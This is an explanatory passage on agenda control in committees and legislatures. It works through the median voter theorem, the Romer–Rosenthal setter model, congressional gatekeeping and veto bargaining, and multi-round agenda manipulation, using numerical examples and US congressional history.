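# Gatekeeping, Proposal Monopoly and Negative Agenda Control in Committees and Legislatures

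## Agenda control, the median voter and the status quo

Agenda control is power over what a group votes on. It takes two main forms. In the first, one person or body has the sole right to make a proposal, which the others can only accept or reject. In the second, a person or body can keep a proposal from coming to a vote, so the existing policy stands. Committee chairs, party leaders and school boards all hold some version of this power, often without controlling a majority of the votes.

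Congressional committees used negative agenda control against the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee in the US Constitution of equal rights regardless of sex. Members of Congress introduced some form of it in every session from 1923 to 1970, and committees held it up nearly every time, according to the National Archives' *Martha Griffiths and the Equal Rights Amendment*. The Senate passed it in 1950 and 1953, both times with a rider that preserved women's existing legal exemptions. The House Judiciary Committee took no action on it for 22 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Emanuel Celler, who had become the committee's chair in 1949, refused to hold hearings. In June 1970, Representative Martha Griffiths of Michigan filed a discharge petition, which allows a majority of House members to pull a bill out of committee. The House passed the amendment on August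 10, by 346 votes to 15 according to the magazine *Ms.*

That lopsided vote is good evidence of support in the House in 1970, but much weaker evidence for 1955. There was no floor vote in between, so the record doesn't show whether a majority formed shortly before Griffiths acted or many years earlier. Because successful blocking prevents a roll call, judging the effect of a chair's inaction requires predicting what the members would have passed had any of them been free to raise the matter. That prediction usually comes from the median voter theorem.

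### Five voters on a line

Suppose that a policy is a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means no spending on some programme and 100 means the most that anyone contemplates. Each member of a committee has an ideal point on this line and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point, in either direction. Economists call preferences of this shape single-peaked. Put five members at 10, 25, 40, 70 and 95. The median voter is the member at 40, with two colleagues on each side. (The average of the five ideal points is 48, but the average plays no part in what follows.)

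Now any member can propose any number, and the committee votes on proposals two at a time. If the existing policy is 90 and someone proposes 60, four of the five members prefer 60, and only the member at 95 objects. A proposal of 45 then beats 60 by three votes to two, and 40 beats 45 by the same margin. Nothing beats 40, because the members at 10, 25 and 40 form a majority against any higher number, and the members at 40, 70 and 95 form a majority against any lower one. The median voter, who is the member at 40, therefore has good reason to propose it if nobody else does.

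The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in his original 1948 paper on the median voter theorem. In a committee of *n* members, with *n* odd, the winning motion is at ideal point number (*n* + 1)/2 in order along the line. Vlek points out in *Duncan Black* that there can be only one such winner, because two motions cannot each have a majority over the other. Black took the argument further in a 1958 book, *The Theory of Committees and Elections*.

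How strongly members feel does not affect the result. The member at 95 could care passionately, or could move to 71, and 40 would still win. If members judge policies by distance alone, the majority sides with the median voter on any pair of options, so the option nearer to 40 wins.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion does not carry over to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. They offer a substitute result in which the average voter's favourite policy is unbeatable, but only under special conditions and only if a challenger needs 64 percent of the vote. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, observe that under simple majority rule in several dimensions, each policy loses to some other for almost every arrangement of preferences. The median is therefore a benchmark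 for disputes that can fairly be described as being over more or less of something. Many budget fights fit that description, but a bill that trades farm subsidies against border policy probably doesn't.

### Taking away the freedom to propose

Black acknowledged that his 1948 argument did not address where motions come from: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions". Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, states the underlying assumption that everyone can propose any alternative at any time. Without that freedom, the member at 40 still has the same vote but may never get the chance to cast it for 40.

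Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, thought the restricted case was closer to the way many public bodies set their spending. A school superintendent or a public works bureau draws up a budget, and residents vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal call the body with this monopoly on proposals the agenda setter. The median voter cannot hold out for a better budget, because only the setter can propose one and the setter will not. They use their setter model to work out how much the setter can extract from voters in that position.

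The status quo, also called the reversion in budget votes, is the policy that holds if voters reject the proposal. The law usually fixes it, so the agenda setter cannot change it, and it may differ from last year's policy. If a library's budget reverts to zero after a "no" vote, a resident who wants a small library may well vote for a large one.

Writers on legislatures often conflate the right to make the only proposal, the right to prevent a vote and the right to veto a finished proposal. The example of the five members shows how much these rights differ. The existing policy is still at 90, and the member at 70, who chairs the committee, has one special right.

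Suppose only the chair can make a proposal, and the other members can only accept or reject it. The chair proposes 70, which passes because four of the five members prefer it to 90.

Suppose instead that the chair can only decide whether a vote takes place, and that the full membership, the floor, can rewrite the proposal. The chair foresees that the floor will move it to 40. Because 40 is 30 points from the chair's ideal and 90 is only 20 points away, the chair schedules no vote. Policy stays at 90, even though four members, including the chair, prefer 70 to 90.

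With a veto, the floor instead settles the content first, and the chair then accepts or rejects it. The members know that the chair will reject 40, or anything else up to 50, in favour of 90, so they pass 51, and the chair accepts it.

| Who may do what | Outcome | Distance from the median's 40 | Distance from the chair's 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may propose | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the chair may propose | 70 | 30 | 0 |
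| The chair may prevent a vote | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| The chair may veto the finished proposal | 51 | 11 | 19 |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Shepsle and Weingast draw a similar distinction in their model of congressional committees. They call gatekeeping an "ex ante" veto, and they call the power to kill a bill after the floor has amended it an "ex post" veto. They add an intermediate case, in which only the committee may propose a change but anyone may then amend it. They argue that a committee with no later say has almost no power over a bill once it releases the bill to the floor.

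A chair can also hold a gatekeeping right without gaining from it. If the existing policy is 20 instead of 90, the chair may still refuse a vote but has no wish to, because the chair prefers the floor's 40 to the existing 20. The right therefore gives the chair no gatekeeping power in this case. Gatekeeping power depends on where the status quo lies, and the range of existing policies that a gatekeeper would protect is called the block-out zone. Political scientists call the ability to keep proposals from a vote "negative agenda control" and the ability to get them to a vote "positive agenda control". A sole proposer who is free to make no proposal has both.

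### Amendments and foresight

Under an open rule the floor may amend a proposal, while under a closed rule it may only accept or reject it. If the chair proposes 70 under an open rule, someone moves to replace it with 40 and wins, but under a closed rule 70 passes. The House used its power to amend in 1971, when the Judiciary Committee added two changes to Griffiths's text of the Equal Rights Amendment. According to the National Archives, the House rejected both changes and passed the amendment as Griffiths had introduced it. If members had faced a single yes-or-no vote on the committee's version, they would have had to accept the changes or lose the amendment.

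Predictions also depend on how far ahead voters look. Sincere voters choose whichever of the two options in front of them they prefer, while sophisticated voters consider the final outcome each option would lead to. The veto example assumes sophisticated voters. Sincere members offered a choice between 40 and 51 would pick 40, and the chair would veto it, leaving them with 90. Aldrich credits the idea of sophisticated voting to Robin Farquharson and remarks that it complicates the proof of Black's theorem without making the theorem obsolete.

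In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) argues that predicting a vote under agenda control requires specifying what the setter and the voters want, the rules, what each participant knows, and how far ahead voters look. In real cases, at least one of these is usually uncertain, often what the participants know. A chair who misjudges what the floor wants may release a bill by mistake or block one needlessly.

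### How a bill moves through the US House

Much of the evidence on agenda control comes from the US House of Representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the House's procedure. A member introduces a bill, and the Speaker refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. If the chair goes ahead with a bill, the committee meets for a "markup", votes on amendments, and decides by majority whether to report the bill to the House. A reported bill goes on a calendar, a list of bills eligible for the floor, and many never leave it. Majority-party leaders largely decide which bills do, and they have two main ways to bring one to the floor. The first, used for most bills that reach the floor, is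 "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. The second is through the Rules Committee, on which the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. This committee writes a "special rule" that sets the time for debate and usually limits amendments to a specified few or bars them all. The House votes on the special rule first, then debates the bill and any permitted amendments, and votes on passage.

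A House bill can die in several places. In 1885 Woodrow Wilson called the committees "dim dungeons of silence", a phrase that Shepsle and Weingast quote. Cox and McCubbins (2005), in *The Bills Reported from Committee*, quote a Republican staff director on a Senate committee: "Democratic bills are going nowhere when we have the gavel." The Rules Committee can stop a bill that another committee has approved. It also decides how freely members can amend a bill on the floor, so it can influence a bill's content as well as block it. Howard Smith, then its chair, refused to schedule hearings on the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A discharge petition fell short of the 218 signatures it needed, but the pressure forced Smith to hold the hearings, according to DocsTeach, the National Archives' site for teachers.

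Members other than the chair and party leaders can also block bills. In the Congress of 2023–24, three seats on the House Rules Committee went to members of the Freedom Caucus, a hard-right Republican group, and an ally. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes how these three repeatedly joined the committee's four Democrats, who voted no by default, to keep legislation off the floor. Those seven votes out of thirteen were enough to stop a bill from reaching the 435-member House by the ordinary route. Leaders could still try to pass it under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote.

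### Measuring the power

Black's theorem identifies the policy the median voter would have chosen, and in all of these cases the distance from that policy to the actual outcome measures the median voter's loss. In the five-member example, the distance is 30 points for the sole proposer, 50 for the gatekeeper and 11 for the holder of the veto. The median voter's loss can differ a good deal from the power holder's gain. The gatekeeping chair leaves policy furthest from the median voter's ideal of 40 and still ends up 20 points from the chair's own ideal, while the chair with the only proposal gets exactly the chair's ideal of 70. A distance of zero does not prove that a chair lacks the right to block, since the chair may want what the median voter wants. An experimenter who pays subjects according to assigned positions knows exactly where the median voter stands, but a student of Congress has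 to infer it, largely from votes that the agenda setters allowed to happen.

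## What a monopoly proposer can extract from one vote

What a sole proposer can get depends on what happens if the vote fails, and Romer and Rosenthal's setter model describes how. In the five-member committee, the chair was the sole proposer and got exactly 70 because the existing policy stood at 90. If it had stood at 20, the median voter at 40 would have rejected anything above 60, so the chair could have got only 60.

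### One proposal and one vote

In the model, a town votes once on next year's budget for a public service. A bigger budget gives residents more of the service but leaves them less money for everything else. Romer and Rosenthal show that, under standard assumptions about tastes and taxes, each resident's preferences are single-peaked. The agenda setter knows these preferences and proposes one budget. Residents vote yes or no, and the proposal passes if at least half vote yes. Otherwise the town gets the legally fixed status quo, which might be zero, last year's spending, or the result of a statutory formula. Everybody votes, nobody trades votes, and indifferent residents vote yes.

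Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. They have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may believe that more schooling is good for the town or may enjoy running a large agency. They suggest that an elected board might behave similarly if the only people willing to spend the time and money that re-election takes are those with a strong interest in schools. They also consider a setter with a high but finite ideal point. The arithmetic below uses this more general version.

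Let *m* be the median voter's ideal point, *q* the status quo and *s* the setter's ideal point, with *s* above *m*. If residents judge budgets only by distance from their ideal points, as the five committee members did, the setter only has to satisfy the median voter.

If *q* is below *m*, the status quo leaves the median voter short by *m* − *q*. The median voter will tolerate an overshoot of the same size, so the highest budget they will accept is *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. The setter proposes that figure, or *s* if *s* is lower.

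If *q* lies between *m* and *s*, the budget stays at *q*. Any increase takes the budget further from the median voter's ideal and fails. A cut would pass, but the setter doesn't want one and nobody else can propose one.

If *q* is above *s*, the setter and the median voter both want a cut. The setter proposes *s*, which passes because it is closer to *m* than *q* is.

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, state the same rule for a legislature that faces an executive's veto, together with its mirror image for a setter who wants less than the other side. With the median voter at 50 and the setter at 80, the rule gives these results:

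| Status quo | Outcome | Median voter's distance from 50 if the vote fails | Median voter's distance from 50 at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

If anyone could make proposals, every row would end at 50. Under the setter's monopoly, the median voter gains nothing when the status quo is 40, 30 or 20, because the budget goes from too low for that voter to too high by the same amount. The setter captures the whole benefit of the change. When the status quo is below 20, the setter's own ideal point becomes the limit. A setter who could get 100 proposes only 80, the budget they prefer, so the median voter ends up better off than under the status quo.

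A setter who only wants to maximise the budget proposes 100 rather than 80 when the status quo is zero, and wins. The town then spends twice what its median voter wants, and that voter is as badly off as with no service.

### Why a worse status quo helps the setter

In the table, lowering the status quo by one unit between 50 and 20 raises the approved budget by one unit. This one-for-one rate assumes that voters dislike a budget above their ideal as much as one equally far below it. Romer and Rosenthal prove that even without this assumption, lowering a status quo that is below the median ideal never lowers the approved budget.

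A resident who prefers a proposal of 65 to a status quo of 40 must have an ideal point above 40, since anyone with an ideal of 40 or less would find 65 worse than 40. The resident's satisfaction is therefore still rising at 40, so they like 30 even less and will also vote for 65 against 30. Lowering the status quo from 40 to 30 thus loses the proposal no votes and may win some. Any increase that would have passed against 40 will also pass against 30, so the setter can do at least as well with the lower status quo.

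The result also holds when the fallback is not just a smaller budget, but involves, for example, different taxes or an old building that the town would otherwise keep using. If one fallback is worse than another for some residents and better for none, everyone who would vote for a proposal over the better fallback will also vote for it over the worse one. The setter can therefore get at least as much with the worse fallback.

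It follows that residents can be better off if the setter may levy some tax without asking them, a conclusion Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". If the law requires a vote on every dollar, the fallback is zero and a budget-maximising setter gets 100. If the law lets the same setter spend 40 without a vote, the setter can get no more than 60. Every resident with an ideal point below 80 prefers 60 to 100. The stricter law protects taxpayers less than it appears to, because it lets the setter threaten to close the service entirely.

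### The old bridge and the new one

So far the setter has always had to satisfy the median voter. Romer and Rosenthal use the example of a bridge to show that the setter may not have to, even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. A highway department proposes to replace an old bridge with a new one, which residents would pay for through a special tax. If they vote no, they keep the old bridge, so each voter compares two different structures rather than two levels of spending on the new bridge.

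In an invented example, voters 1, 2 and 3 would ideally spend 30, 50 and 70 on the new bridge, and each values their own ideal bridge at 60 points. For every unit of spending above or below that ideal, voter 1 loses one point, voter 2 two and voter 3 four. Each voter accepts any new bridge worth at least as much to them as the old one, and the department proposes the most expensive bridge that two of them will accept.

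| Value of the old bridge | Voter 1 accepts | Voter 2 accepts | Voter 3 accepts | Approved spending | Decisive voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 90 | 20 to 80 | 55 to 85 | 85 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 to 78 | 26 to 74 | 58 to 82 | 78 | 1 |
| 28 | 0 to 62 | 34 to 66 | 62 to 78 | 66 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 to 50 | 40 to 60 | 65 to 75 | 50 | 1 |
| 52 | 22 to 38 | 46 to 54 | 68 to 72 | None | None |

The decisive voter is the one whose limit stops the department from asking for more, and this voter changes as the old bridge gets better. Voter 2, who has the median ideal point, is decisive in only one row. In Romer and Rosenthal's drawing the order is different, but the decisive role also shifts back and forth among all three voters. They conclude that it is misleading to assume the setter must always please the middle group.

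The town also spends the most on a new bridge when the old one is in the worst condition. If the old bridge is worthless, the town spends 85, although all three voters would rather spend 70. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge whatever the old one is worth, provided that replacement is worthwhile.

The example also shows an advantage of having a setter. Suppose the old bridge is worth 44 points and anyone may make proposals. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a new bridge costing 44 to the old one. Voters 2 and 3 prefer spending 50 to spending 44. But voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge to spending 50, which returns the town to the old bridge. Free proposals therefore lead to no stable result, whereas a setter who offers 46 settles the matter in one vote. Romer and Rosenthal count this decisiveness as an advantage of a controlled agenda, though not necessarily one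 that justifies the loss to voters.

### How zero-base budgeting can raise spending

When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, Congress was considering a bill for zero-base budgeting, which would require federal programmes to be justified from scratch every five years so that none continued out of habit. Critics mostly objected to the work involved, or to the thought of national defence starting from zero. Romer and Rosenthal objected that a zero base could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to discipline.

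Suppose the median legislator wants to spend 50 on a programme, the agency wants 80, and the programme now costs 60. Under the setter formula, the budget stays at 60 if current spending is the fallback. If a reform meant to remove the 10 units of excess lowers the fallback to zero, the agency can raise the budget by 20, to 80, because the median legislator prefers 80 to nothing.

The result reverses for a programme that the majority hardly values. If the median legislator wants to spend only 5 and the programme costs 30, the agency keeps all 30 when the fallback is current spending, but can get at most 10 when the fallback is zero. Zero-base budgeting should therefore reduce spending on unpopular programmes but backfire on popular ones.

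Romer and Rosenthal extend their reasoning here beyond what they formally prove. The argument requires the agency to control the proposal, and the agency would lose that control if a committee examined each budget and wrote its own figure. They worried that a committee swamped with reviews or distracted by a crisis would approve whatever the agencies sent. They thought a fallback above zero would better restrain spending on programmes that most legislators want to keep.

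### Relaxing the assumptions

These results assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences, has no rivals, calls only one vote and cannot change the status quo. Each assumption fails in some real settings, and the effect on the setter's power depends on which one fails.

A setter who knows the voters' preferences never loses a vote, because the setter has no reason to propose something that will fail. Cameron and McCarty conclude that researchers cannot infer how much power a veto confers from how often it is used. Voters who never reject a budget may still have forced the setter to moderate every one.

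Proposals can fail when the setter doesn't know what the median voter will accept. Suppose the status quo is 20, the setter's ideal is 80, and the median voter is at either 50 or 35. A median voter at 50 would accept 80, but one at 35 would accept no more than 50. A proposal of 50 passes either way but leaves the setter 30 units from the ideal. A proposal of 80 gives the setter the ideal if it passes, but leaves the setter 60 units away if it fails. In Cameron and McCarty's version of this problem, the setter gambles whenever the chance that the median voter is at 35 is below a threshold, which is one half with these numbers. A setter who puts that chance at 40 percent proposes 80 and expects it to fail two times in five. At 60 percent, the setter proposes 50, and a median voter who is really at 50 gets their ideal budget. Voters therefore benefit from seeming harder to please than they are.

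A proposer who is unsure what a veto player wants may do better by offering a choice of policies. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) models a proposer who offers a menu of policies to a single person with a veto, called Vetoer. If Vetoer's ideal point is more likely to lie near the status quo than near the proposer's ideal, the proposer's best menu contains every policy between the two. Vetoer then often gets exactly the policy they want, and their private information removes most of the proposer's advantage. If Vetoer's ideal point is more likely to lie near the proposer's, and the proposer's loss is proportional to a policy's distance from the proposer's ideal, the best menu contains only that ideal. The proposer therefore loses most from not knowing Vetoer's preferences when a veto is a serious risk.

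Proposers can also try to learn about the vetoer's ideal point. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), neither side initially knows it, but the proposer can run a public test. With the best possible test, a single proposal is optimal, so the proposer no longer needs a menu.

Voters may be the uninformed side instead, which helps the setter. Voters judge a proposal against the fallback they expect. A median voter at 50 who believes the fallback is 20, when it is 30, will approve a proposal as high as 80 instead of 70. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, estimated that Oregon school spending rose considerably because voters overlooked state grants that were part of the fallback.

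The setter loses its monopoly if others can also make proposals. Suppose the status quo is 30 and the setter proposes 70, but a group that wants low spending can put its own budget on the ballot. A budget of 35 would beat 70 because it is closer to the median voter's preferred 50. The setter could answer with 60, the group with 45, and so on towards 50. For the same reason, a well-informed setter should not offer a second proposal that competes with its first. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (2014) includes the prediction that setters should put one proposal on the ballot even if they are allowed two.

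The argument for convergence assumes that rivals can enter cheaply and know what voters want. Romer and Rosenthal noted that organising low-demand residents could be very costly, and they left open whether competition would bring policy all the way to the median or leave the setter some power. In later models, the outcome depends on conditions. *Political resource allocation*, an article on voter initiatives that shares the 1978 paper's main title, notes that earlier research expected initiatives to pull policy towards the median voter. In its own model, the effect varies with how badly representatives serve voters and how uncertain voters' preferences are.

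A proposer can also gain power without a formal monopoly by having the only good proposal. In *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship*, Hirsch and Shotts model two factions that spend effort improving the quality of their own proposals. The decision maker can choose any policy, but gets the added quality only by choosing the proposal that a faction developed. A faction working alone can therefore get a policy accepted that leans its own way, because it is better made than the alternatives. Competition from a second faction weakens this power and gives the decision maker policies closer to what they want.

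If everyone's preferences are known, the proposer makes the same offer whether there is one round or many, a result Cameron and McCarty attribute to the political scientist David Primo. The voter gains nothing by rejecting the first offer because they expect the same offer next time. If the proposer is uncertain about the voter's preferences, a rejection can change what the proposer believes, and *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that further offers can either erode the proposer's power or preserve it.

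A setter would gain a lot from controlling the status quo. If the median voter's ideal budget is 50 and the setter's is 80, lowering the status quo from 40 to 20 raises the approved budget from 60 to 80. The setter would want to lower it before the vote and make sure that nobody could undo the change afterwards, because a threat to close the schools has little force if voters expect the state to reopen them the next day.

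The US Congress faces this problem with its own committees. If Congress and the president have not enacted an agency's annual funding by the start of the fiscal year, the agency's legal funding falls to zero. The Appropriations Committees could exploit this by offering members a choice between an inflated budget and a shutdown. Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988), in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, give two reasons why this rarely happened. Committee members seldom wanted a shutdown, so the threat was not credible. Congress had also, for more than a century, habitually passed temporary funding laws called continuing resolutions. These usually let agencies spend at last year's rate, or at a lower rate if the House, or both chambers, had already approved one. Kiewiet and McCubbins call this formula the Fenno Rule, after the political scientist who described it,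 and interpret it as members' insurance against extortion by their committees.

Kiewiet and McCubbins also heard a more ordinary explanation from a senior committee staff member. Temporary funding at a generous rate could lead agencies to hire people for work that the final budget cancelled. Both explanations may be right. Either way, the practical fallback was well above zero, and everyone could predict it.

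### Congress as the setter and the president as the voter

The continuing resolution also shapes bargaining between Congress and the president. Congress writes the spending bill, and the president can sign or veto it but cannot change the figures. Congress is therefore the agenda setter, and the president is like the median voter in a budget referendum. Kiewiet and McCubbins used this arrangement to explain why the veto is much more useful to presidents who want lower spending than to those who want higher spending.

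Suppose the median member of Congress wants to give an agency 60 and a continuing resolution would give it 40. A president who wants 70 can't credibly threaten a veto, because vetoing 60 would lead to 40, which is further from 70, and Congress knows it. The agency gets 60, just as it would if the president had no veto.

A president who wants 45 is better placed, because this president prefers 40 to 60 and can credibly threaten to veto 60. By the setter formula, Congress can go no higher than 2 × 45 − 40, or 50. The president has cut spending by 10 without using the veto.

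Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber, which limits the veto threat. Suppose the member whose vote would complete the two thirds has an ideal point of 47 and so prefers anything up to 54 to the continuing resolution's 40. Congress can then pass 54 over the president's objection, and the president's influence shrinks from 10 units to 6. A president who wants less than Congress does not always have influence. For example, a president at 55 prefers 60 to 40 and would sign the bill that Congress wanted anyway.

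The asymmetry arises because the fallback is lower than what Congress wants. Failure to agree means less spending, so only a president who can accept less can use a veto as a threat. The reverse holds when the fallback is high. Kiewiet and McCubbins give the example of farm price supports, which would revert to levels set in a 1938 law, far above those of the 1980s. There, the veto helps only a president who wants more than Congress does.

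To test the theory, Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidents' requests with final appropriations for 43 federal agencies in fiscal years 1948 to 1979. Because they could not observe the ideal point of the median member of Congress, they inferred which side wanted less from whether the president's request was above or below the final figure. They estimated that a 1 percent larger request went with an appropriation about 1 percent larger when the president wanted less than Congress, but only about 0.46 percent larger when the president wanted more. The share of Democrats in Congress, election years and unemployment all affected appropriations when the president wanted more, which gave Congress the advantage, but had almost no detectable effect when the president wanted less.

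The difference between the two figures supports the asymmetry, but the 0.46 figure contradicts the strict model, which predicts no influence for a president who wants more. Kiewiet and McCubbins suggest that such presidents had other resources, such as public appeals and favours, or benefited because Congress packs many agencies into one bill. Sorting cases by whether the request exceeded the outcome is also risky, because the outcome is what the analysis is trying to explain. Kiewiet and McCubbins corrected for this by using estimated probabilities instead. Separately, they replaced the president's actual requests with predicted ones, because unmeasured influences on appropriations might also be related to the requests. They called the predictions only adequate, though a simpler method gave much the same results. Cameron and McCarty, reviewing the field 16 years later, counted the study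 as support for the model.

Actual vetoes fit this pattern. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills between 1948 and 1979, none of them because it spent too little. Even when Jimmy Carter vetoed a 1978 public works bill whose total was below his request, he objected that its new projects would cost more in the long run. However, a model with full information predicts no vetoes. Kiewiet and McCubbins explain those that occurred as position-taking for voters. The vetoes may also have resulted from misjudgement by Congress, as in Cameron and McCarty's model.

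The same president can therefore be strong on one part of the budget and weak on another. Ronald Reagan wanted to restrain domestic programmes and expand defence, and the threat of a veto was useful only for the first. For fiscal 1982 the administration sought a 26 percent increase in defence spending and got almost all of it. For fiscal 1986 it asked for a 17 percent increase and got 1 percent. Kiewiet and McCubbins attribute the defence figures in both years mainly to what Congress wanted, which had changed in between.

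## What changes when the proposer can propose again or bundle issues

A sole proposer gains nothing from extra votes when policies differ along only one dimension and the proposer knows everyone's preferences. Extra votes matter when policies differ along several dimensions or the proposer has to guess what voters will accept.

### Leading sincere voters through a cycle

When a decision has several parts, majority preferences can form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a setter can use such cycles to lead sincere voters to any outcome by putting policies to the vote in the right order. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved that the cycles generally include almost every policy, so a chain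 of majority votes connects almost any two policies. The chain can even end at a policy that everybody likes less than some alternative.

The chain may be very long. Suppose all the voters' ideal points lie within 1 unit of a common centre and voters judge policies by distance. No voter will then prefer a policy that is more than 2 units further from the centre than the current one, so a setter who starts at the centre must win at least 50 votes in a row to reach a policy 100 units away. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, develop a more general limit from the "yolk", the smallest circle that meets every line with at most half of the ideal points on either side. They find that policy is much easier to move towards the centre than away from it, and expect plausible agendas to end somewhere central.

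Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use a small example that separates the effects of cycles, foresight and the setter's freedom to adapt. There are four policies, three voters and a setter who has no vote:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
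| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The status quo is z, the setter's last choice. If voters vote sincerely, the setter proposes y, then x, then w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x. Each proposal passes two to one, and the group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z.

### What foresight prevents

Sophisticated voters who knew that agenda in advance would stop it at y, because they would see that if x passed, w would beat it in the final vote. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they would reject x and then reject w.

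The setter can still get x by announcing a different agenda, with x first and y second. If x passes, it will beat y in the second vote. If x fails, y will beat z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 approve x. Voter 1 prefers z to x but votes for x because z would lose to y in the second vote.

No fixed agenda lets the setter reach w, because z covers w. One policy covers another if a majority strictly prefers the first to the second, and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. Here everyone prefers z to w, and y, the only policy that beats z, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x.

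Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that a setter with a fixed agenda and sophisticated voters can obtain only policies that the status quo does not cover. These are the policies that beat the status quo by majority vote or beat another policy that does. An early version of their work, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concluded more broadly that majority preferences alone reveal little about what an institution will choose, which also depends on how it builds its agenda.

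### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

Real setters often decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. In Ali, Bernheim and colleagues' model, the setter can do this but cannot make binding promises about later proposals. Everyone knows how many votes there will be. A proposal that passes becomes the new default, and the default after the final vote takes effect.

With one vote left, the setter proposes their favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. Working backwards from there gives the final outcome for every default and every number of remaining votes:

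| Current default | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three votes and a status quo of z, the setter first proposes y. If y passes, the group will end up with w after the two remaining votes. If y fails, z remains the default and the group will end up with x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve y. The second vote, on x against y, also determines whether the group ends up with w or x, as does the third. Voters 1 and 3 win both, and the group reaches w.

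The setter makes the same proposals that would have worked on sincere voters, but the voters now vote quite differently. In the first round, voter 1 chooses their least favourite policy, y, over their favourite, z. In the second, voter 3 chooses their least favourite, x, over their favourite, y, while voter 2 opposes x, their first choice, because it leads to w. Although everyone votes correctly given what will follow, all three voters end up with a policy they like less than the one they started with.

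A pact to keep z would fail unless the voters could bind themselves to it. If z were still the default at the last vote, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would want to accept. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs could resist such a setter.

The result depends on a condition called manipulability. A choice is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. In the example, y improves on z, x improves on y, and w improves on x. The theorem assumes that the set of policies is finite and that nobody is indifferent between any two of them. If the number of votes is at least the number of policies minus one, the setter gets their favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the status quo, if and only if the choice is manipulable. Equilibrium here means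 that everyone acts in their own interest at every stage and votes as if their vote were decisive.

The proof extends the reasoning in the table. Each additional vote moves the final outcome to the setter's favourite improvement on what it would otherwise have been. The process can stop only at a policy that has no improvement, and in a manipulable choice the only such policy is the setter's favourite policy overall.

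Without manipulability, being unable to make binding promises can hurt the setter. Suppose a majority instead prefers x to both w and z, and prefers w to y, while y still beats z. A setter who could commit to proposing w first and y second would get w, because voters would accept it to avoid y. If the setter cannot commit, voters know that if they reject w, the setter will propose x rather than y, so they reject w and get x.

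### Why three issues usually suffice

Manipulability fails when policies lie on a single line, because the setter and the median voter disagree about which way to move any policy between their ideal points. With two issues, it fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. With three or more issues, and voters who judge policies by distance, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points. Special alignments, such as four ideal points in the same plane, may be exceptions.

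The geometric argument for three issues starts from a policy that is, say, 10 units from the setter's ideal. A shift of 0.1 units at right angles to the line towards that ideal increases the distance by only about 0.0005 units. In three dimensions these sideways shifts form a plane, and unless ideal points align exactly, some majority gains from one of them. The setter can then add a much smaller step towards their own ideal that more than offsets the added distance. If both steps are small enough, the majority still gains from the combined move.

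With two issues, the sideways shifts form a single line. The median voter theorem applies again on that line, and the current policy may already be at the median. In that case, no sideways shift would attract a majority, so the setter could not build a winning proposal from one.

According to Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, a setter with enough rounds of voting can get arbitrarily close to their ideal outcome, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. In the continuous case, the result also requires voters to break ties consistently. Under a fixed agenda, by contrast, sophisticated voters who nearly agree can keep the outcome close to the status quo.

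The number of rounds matters because each additional vote moves the outcome by one majority-approved step. The earlier minimum of 50 votes therefore applies to this setter too. A committee whose members largely agree may be safe in practice because it won't hold 50 votes on one subject.

### Bundling, money and future favours

A setter facing a dispute over one or two issues can gain by adding others until there are three. An added issue can help even if its status quo is already exactly what the setter wants, because the setter needs only the option of trading it against the others.

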